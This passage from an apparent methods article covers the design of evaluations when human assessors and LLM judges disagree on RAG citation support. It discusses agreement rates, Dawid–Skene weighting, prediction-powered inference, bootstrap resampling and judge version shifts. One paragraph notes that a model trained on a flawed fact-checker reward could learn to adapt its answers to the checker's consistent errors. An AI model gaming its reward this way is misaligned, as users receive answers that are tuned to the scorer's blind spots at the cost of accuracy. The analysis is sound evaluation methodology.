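The 75 percent agreement is also hard to apply to the reported rates. If people flagged no more claims than the grader did, 25 percent disagreement means the grader flagged at least 12.5 percent of the claims in the comparison, far more than the 4.5 percent it flagged for the new model. The comparison probably contained a larger share of apparent errors than the new model's answers, so agreement on those answers may be different. A catch rate and a false alarm rate would have made it possible to correct the reported rates.

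The improvement over o3 is more credible than either model's error rate alone. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 percent of correct claims from both models, the true reduction in errors would be about 85 percent instead of the reported 65 percent. The true reduction would be smaller than reported if the new model's errors were subtler than o3's and the grader missed more of them.

OpenAI used a second procedure for public sets of factual questions. In it, o3 listed the claims in each answer and then checked them on the web in batches of ten. The card's description of this procedure gives no figure for human agreement. o3 also graded its own answers, which raises a problem of circularity, but it found more than five times as many errors in them as in the new model's, so simple favouritism toward itself can't explain the result.

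Developers also use fact checkers to train language models. Seo and colleagues cite three projects from 2023 and 2024 in which a checker served as a reward model, scoring a language model's answers so that training could make high-scoring answers more likely. They report no human agreement figures for those projects.

Training requires so many judgments that developers prefer small checkers. Seo and colleagues found that one of these, MiniCheck, trailed o1 particularly on claims that require several steps of reasoning. A model trained with such a checker could learn to avoid correct conclusions drawn from several sources and stay close to the wording of one. Random errors in the reward would mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to adapt its answers to consistent errors.

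Jain and colleagues propose combining human and AI ratings to train, evaluate and monitor models, but their experiments tested only the scoring of a fixed set of sentences. The AI checker matched the human reference labels on 87.7 percent of all the sentences, but on only 60.5 percent of those where its confidence was lowest. The average would therefore be a poor guide for a monitor that sends only the doubtful cases to people.

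## How should an evaluation be designed when assessors disagree?

Clear instructions prevent some disagreement, and the evaluator has to measure the rest. The evaluator makes most of the design choices before labeling starts. If only one person judges each topic, nobody can find out afterwards how much a second person's labels would have differed.

### Write down what counts

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that run transit kiosks, had a criterion that nobody had fully defined. In some cases a model offered a valid route that broke a rule in its instructions. The LLM judge marked this down, while both human annotators gave credit for it. More careful reading wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because somebody first had to decide whether the rule or the passenger's journey mattered more.

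Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had two LLM judges score 26 answers on four criteria. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 for connecting findings from at least two papers, which a judge could count, but only 0.04 for groundedness, a general impression of whether the claims trace back to the sources. As Cochran acknowledges, four criteria are too few to show that the way each was defined caused this gap in agreement. But reporting agreement separately for each criterion takes little extra work.

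Instructions for judging support should settle the cases that divided assessors at TREC and elsewhere. They should cover whether several citations count together, whether the reader may add up numbers, how far a sentence may generalise from its source, and how to grade a passage that is on topic but supports nothing in the sentence. To find other cases, two people can label 30 items in a trial round, compare their reasons and revise the instructions. The evaluator then discards those labels.

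The evaluator should also set the decision rule now. For example, a new system might replace the old one only if it leads by at least three points under each assessor's judgments.

### More topics or more assessors?

A second assessor for every topic uses up money that could pay for more topics. A simple model shows which is better for comparing two systems:

variance of the measured difference = T/n + A/(n × k) + H/m

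Here n is the number of topics, k is the number of assessors per topic and m is the total number of assessors. T describes how much the real difference between the systems varies from topic to topic, A describes an assessor's quirks on a single topic, and H describes the habits an assessor brings to every topic. Suppose T is 0.0100, A is 0.0064 and H is 0.0016, and the budget covers 100 assignments, each with one assessor judging one topic.

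| Topics | Assessors per topic | Assessors in total | Typical error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.031 |

With 100 assignments, n × k is always 100, so the middle term is the same in every row. Judging each topic twice halves the number of topics, which doubles the first term. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern by resampling real ratings. Studies with one rating per document consistently produced more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

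Writing new topics also costs money. With these values and the same ten assessors, a second assessor per topic is worthwhile only if preparing a topic costs more than about three times as much as judging it.

The number of assessors matters more than the number of labels per topic. If two assessors share 100 topics, the error is much larger than if ten do, because the habits of only two people hardly average out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that statistical tests needed a larger budget to reach significance when the tests accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

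All this applies only to comparing systems. Labels on other topics don't help with a decision about one answer, so a second opinion on that answer is more useful.

### Label a random share twice

Even if most topics get one assessor, a second person should label perhaps a tenth of the items. These labels are needed to tell whether an LLM judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. Neither TREC comparison of support labels could establish this.

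The evaluator should choose items for re-judging at random, since re-judging only the disputed ones misses the errors that both sides share. To avoid anchoring, the second assessor should see neither the first label nor any machine label.

With 500 double-labelled citations and 70 percent agreement, the margin of error on the agreement rate is about four points, or more if many of the citations come from the same answers. But if only 5 percent of citations are unsupported, the sample will contain only about 25 unsupported ones. To include more, the evaluator can oversample citations that a machine flagged, mix them with the others so that assessors can't recognise them, and give each one less weight to correct for its higher chance of selection.

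The sample should also include the kind of answers being evaluated. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether LLM judges could replace human reviewers. Measured against an expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. Five reviewers are too few to settle the matter, but evidently a judge that passes on human texts can't be assumed to pass on AI answers.

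### Combine the labels or keep them all

If several assessors label each item, the simplest way to get one label is a majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method instead estimates how reliable each assessor is. It starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and calculates how often each assessor disagrees with them. It then works out new labels, giving reliable assessors more weight, and repeats these steps until the labels stop changing.

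Suppose two assessors are each right 60 percent of the time and a third is right 95 percent of the time. In a two-way choice, the weight of a vote is the logarithm of the odds that the assessor is right. The weights are 0.41 for each weaker assessor and 2.94 for the strong one, so the strong assessor outvotes the other two.

Weighting assessors, as the Dawid–Skene method does, helps mainly when they differ in quality. *Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on relevance labels from crowd workers. On a 2009 TREC collection, majority labels matched NIST's assessors for 65 percent of documents and Dawid–Skene labels for 70 percent. On a 2014 collection with more consistent workers, the figures were 80 and 81 percent.

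Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one correct label and that assessors make mistakes independently. Like MACE, the program that merged the AmbiFC votes, it can therefore give less weight to assessors who simply read a request differently. If most assessors share a mistake, it gives more weight to those who make it.

The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for language models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same small Qwen model judge pairs of answers repeatedly and took a majority vote. Going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

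It therefore seems best to store every label with an anonymous assessor number and to combine labels only when an analysis needs it, because an evaluator can't recover the individual labels from a majority vote.

Kutlu and colleagues also split the work between crowd workers and trusted assessors. When NIST's assessors judged the most disputed topics, they had to supply only 15 to 20 percent of the labels on the 2014 collection, but 55 percent on the 2009 collection, for the resulting ranking to reach a tau of 0.9 with the ranking from NIST's labels alone. This method requires knowing in advance which topics the two groups will dispute. Giving the trusted assessors the highest-ranked documents doesn't require that, and it beat random assignment on the 2014 collection but not on the 2009 collection.

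### Ask which of two answers is better

People may find it easier to compare two answers than to grade each one. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 TREC topics. Each topic had six answers with citations, three written by people and three by GPT-4o. Five crowd workers compared each pair on seven questions, such as which answer covered more aspects of the topic.

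| Type of judgment | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Pairs, all workers | 0.19 |
| Pairs, without the least reliable workers | 0.41 |
| Single answers, without the least reliable workers | 0.21 |

Gienapp and colleagues used MACE to identify unreliable workers. Removing people who disagree with the rest raises agreement almost automatically, so the rise from 0.19 to 0.41 is little evidence of quality. Comparing 0.41 with 0.21 is fairer because both figures were calculated after this removal, although the test of single answers covered only 47 answers.

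About a fifth of the pairs had no clear winner on most questions. Three experts who judged 30 of these hardly agreed either, with an average alpha of 0.03. A tie is probably the right result for such pairs, and forcing people to choose would only add noise.

Gienapp and colleagues turned comparisons into a ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength. The chance that answer X beats answer Y is X's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75 percent of comparisons.

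*JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons can come close to the correct ranking even if each annotator is only modestly accurate. For example, if 25 people are each right 60 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 85 percent of the time.

Comparing every pair of answers becomes expensive as the number of answers grows, because six answers make 15 pairs per topic but 40 make 780. Gienapp and colleagues paid $0.30 for five votes on one question. At that price, asking one question about each of the 780 pairs would cost $234 per topic. In practice, an evaluator would compare a sample of the pairs.

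Pairwise comparison also doesn't replace checking citations. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because judging it requires reading the sources closely. An answer can win every comparison on style and coverage while citing pages that don't support it.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. An LLM judge labels every citation and people label a random sample of them. For a support rate, the general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) amounts to:

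estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate outside the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

The factor λ weights the machine labels. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and when λ is 1, it is the plain version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, which subtracts the judge's average error from its overall rate. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased. A judge that is too generous is equally generous inside and outside a random sample, apart from chance, so the excess cancels out.

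Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people as often as GPT-4o agreed with NIST's assessors in 2024, when only citations rated "full" count as supported. The judge accepts 46 percent of 10,000 citations. On another 400 randomly sampled citations, people accept 41 percent and the judge accepts 48 percent.

| Method | Estimated support rate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
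| Human labels only | 41% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| Plain correction, λ = 1 | 0.41 + (0.46 − 0.48) = 39% | 2.6 points | 360 |
| Weighted correction, λ = 0.47 | 0.41 + 0.47 × (0.46 − 0.48) = 40% | 2.2 points | 510 |

The plain correction is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge and the assessors disagree on 26 percent of citations, which adds more noise than the extra labels remove. With the best weight, 10,000 machine labels are worth about 110 additional human labels. If the judge disagreed with the assessors on only 10 percent of citations, the 400 human labels combined with the machine labels would be worth about 1,000 human labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this equivalent number of human labels the effective sample size. It is a better guide to a judge's usefulness here than the number of labels the judge can produce.

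The method has several conditions:

- The human sample must come from the same population as the machine labels. Last year's labels can't correct the judge's errors on this year's systems.
- Most versions assume that earlier results don't affect which items people label next, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Some newer versions allow it.
- The usual confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding labels until a difference becomes significant will find too many differences.
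- The calculation has to use the right unit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to measures such as precision, where people label documents but each query gets one score. Citations within one answer are not independent either, so it is simplest to sample whole topics and correct each topic's score.

An evaluator comparing systems also has to estimate the correction separately for each one, because a judge may score some systems more generously than others.

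### Resample both topics and assessors

Confidence intervals usually show how much a result might change with other topics. If assessors disagree, the interval should also show how much it might change with other people. The bootstrap can do both when several assessors have each judged all topics:

1. Draw as many topics as the test has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
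2. Draw assessors in the same way and average the scores from their labels.
3. Rank the systems.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and report how often each system beats each of the others.

If different people judged different topics, the evaluator can resample the assessors first and then the topics each one judged. *JudgmentBench* resamples annotators and then their evaluations.

When a confidence interval is computed by resampling, each annotator should be drawn along with all of their judgments. *LongEval* (2023), a guide to evaluating summaries, instead draws annotators separately for each item. A strict annotator's habits then average out like random noise, so the interval is too narrow if those habits affect the comparison.

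The bootstrap can only resample the assessors who took part. With two assessors, half of the draws contain both and the rest contain one of them twice, so the result reveals little about how a third person would judge. Ranking the systems separately under each assessor is then more informative. If X leads by four points with Anna's labels and trails by four with Ben's, the average shows a tie, which matches neither assessor's results.

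*Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) reports scores for two annotators who marked passages in prompts in six languages. Against the benchmark's reference labels, annotator A scored 91.6 and annotator B 88.8. Against a reviewer's labels, A scored 86.7 and B 86.8. The annotators' work was the same both times, but the benchmark's reference labels resembled A's more closely than B's. An interval that covered only the choice of prompts would not have included this effect of the choice of reference labels.

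### A preregistered comparison

Cochran's study illustrates these choices in practice. In May 2026, Cochran preregistered the study by publishing its hypotheses and decision rules in advance. It compared two systems for answering questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers once for each question, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from them. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both.

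The registered tests used scores from LLM judges. Cochran later added a check of individual citations, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether the cited text supported each claim. In the first version, 40.2 percent of the wiki's cited claims were supported, compared with 18.9 percent for the search system.

Two annotators then independently labelled 100 of the claims, 50 from each system, without knowing that there were two systems. Before they started, Cochran had decided to count the automatic scorer as validated only if it matched the annotators on at least 70 percent of claims, with a kappa of at least 0.40. The annotators agreed with each other on 94 claims. The scorer agreed with one annotator on 54 claims and with the other on 50.

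This check exposed a programming error. The script had cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters, which shortened the evidence for 128 of the search system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's. Rerunning the scorer would not have revealed the error, because its scores were fairly consistent between runs. The order reversed when the scorer was given the full passages.

| Labels | Search system: supported | Wiki: supported |
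|---|---|---|
| Scorer, shortened passages | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Scorer, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Annotator 1 | 78% | 78% |
| Annotator 2 | 78% | 86% |

The scorer's rows cover all cited claims, while the annotators' rows cover only the sample. The corrected scorer matched one annotator on 69 claims and the other on 65, so it still failed the test against both. It was stricter than either annotator, although all three had the same definitions. The language models at TREC, by contrast, were more lenient than people.

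The scorer failed narrowly at 69, and with 100 claims the margin of error is about nine points. The result also depends on whether "the annotators" in the rule means each person or their consensus. Cochran had planned to settle the annotators' six disagreements but didn't. Depending on how they were settled, the corrected scorer would have matched the consensus labels on 64 to 70 claims, so it could have barely passed. A rule should specify which of the two the scorer has to match.

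The study's main p-values, 0.11 and 0.37, are for claims with no support at all, not for the support rates in the table. Such claims made up 16 percent of the search system's sample for both annotators, compared with 6 and 10 percent of the wiki's. The corresponding p-values for the support rates are 1.0 and 0.30. Neither annotator's labels show a clear difference between the systems on either measure.

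Another test gives p = 0.049 for unsupported claims with the first annotator's labels, just below the usual limit of 0.05. But this test adjusts for the sample containing a large share of the 373 cited claims, so its result applies only to those claims, while a reader choosing a system wants to know about future answers. The test also assumes that claims from the same answer are independent, although each sample came from at most 13 answers, with about four claims per answer. If claims within an answer had a correlation of 0.2, the p-value would rise to about 0.12.

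### When the judge changes

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge for years will eventually have to replace it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals.

| Replacement | Average score | Tau between old and new | Top 30% that changed | Change beyond a rerun of the same version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | higher | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
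| Gemma 3 to 4 | no clear change | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | higher | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column shows that for Qwen and Mistral, most of the change in the top 30 percent would also have occurred on a second run of the same version. Gemma shows the clearest change in preferences between versions, even though its average hardly moved. The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each one.

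These scores are for single proposals, and a ranking of systems averaged over many topics would probably change less. The study still shows that comparing average scores isn't enough. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. If most scores are identical, the evaluator shouldn't use the judge. If the order has changed, the evaluator should rescore the old results or keep the old judge. If only the level has changed, recalibration may be enough. When they tried this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly detected a stricter judge but underestimated the shift, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on a larger set.

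Newer judges aren't necessarily better either. Yang and colleagues tested successive versions from two model families on four datasets, and only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a reliable improvement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges and found that their rankings changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks.

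*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep testing LLM judges on new human labels. Teams submit their judges as software, and the organisers run them on answers from current TREC tasks. The judges produce their results before the human labels exist, so no model can have learned those labels in training. The organisers can also rerun an old judge on next year's systems to see whether its agreement with people has declined.

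The first results are for simple baselines. Two language models from 2024 graded whole answers from 0 to 3, and a program without a language model scored them by length and the words they shared with the query. The table shows Kendall's tau with the official rankings.

| Judge | DRAGUN, reports on news articles | RAG, vital nuggets | RAGTIME, nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and length | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
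| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The correlations for RAGTIME are the highest but the least informative. Farzi and colleagues explain that a program using Llama 3.3 produced the official scores for that task, so the correlations partly measure how well two language models agree. In the RAG column, the better judge reached a tau of 0.51, but only 0.33 on a version that gives more weight to the top systems.

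On DRAGUN, counting words and measuring length ranked the systems better than either language model. GPT-OSS 120B reached a tau of 0.87 on this task when Zhang, Smucker and Clarke gave it the assessors' list of questions and answers. It is a newer model and ranked a slightly different set of runs, but the list probably explains much of the gap, because the baseline judges had to guess what the assessors were looking for.
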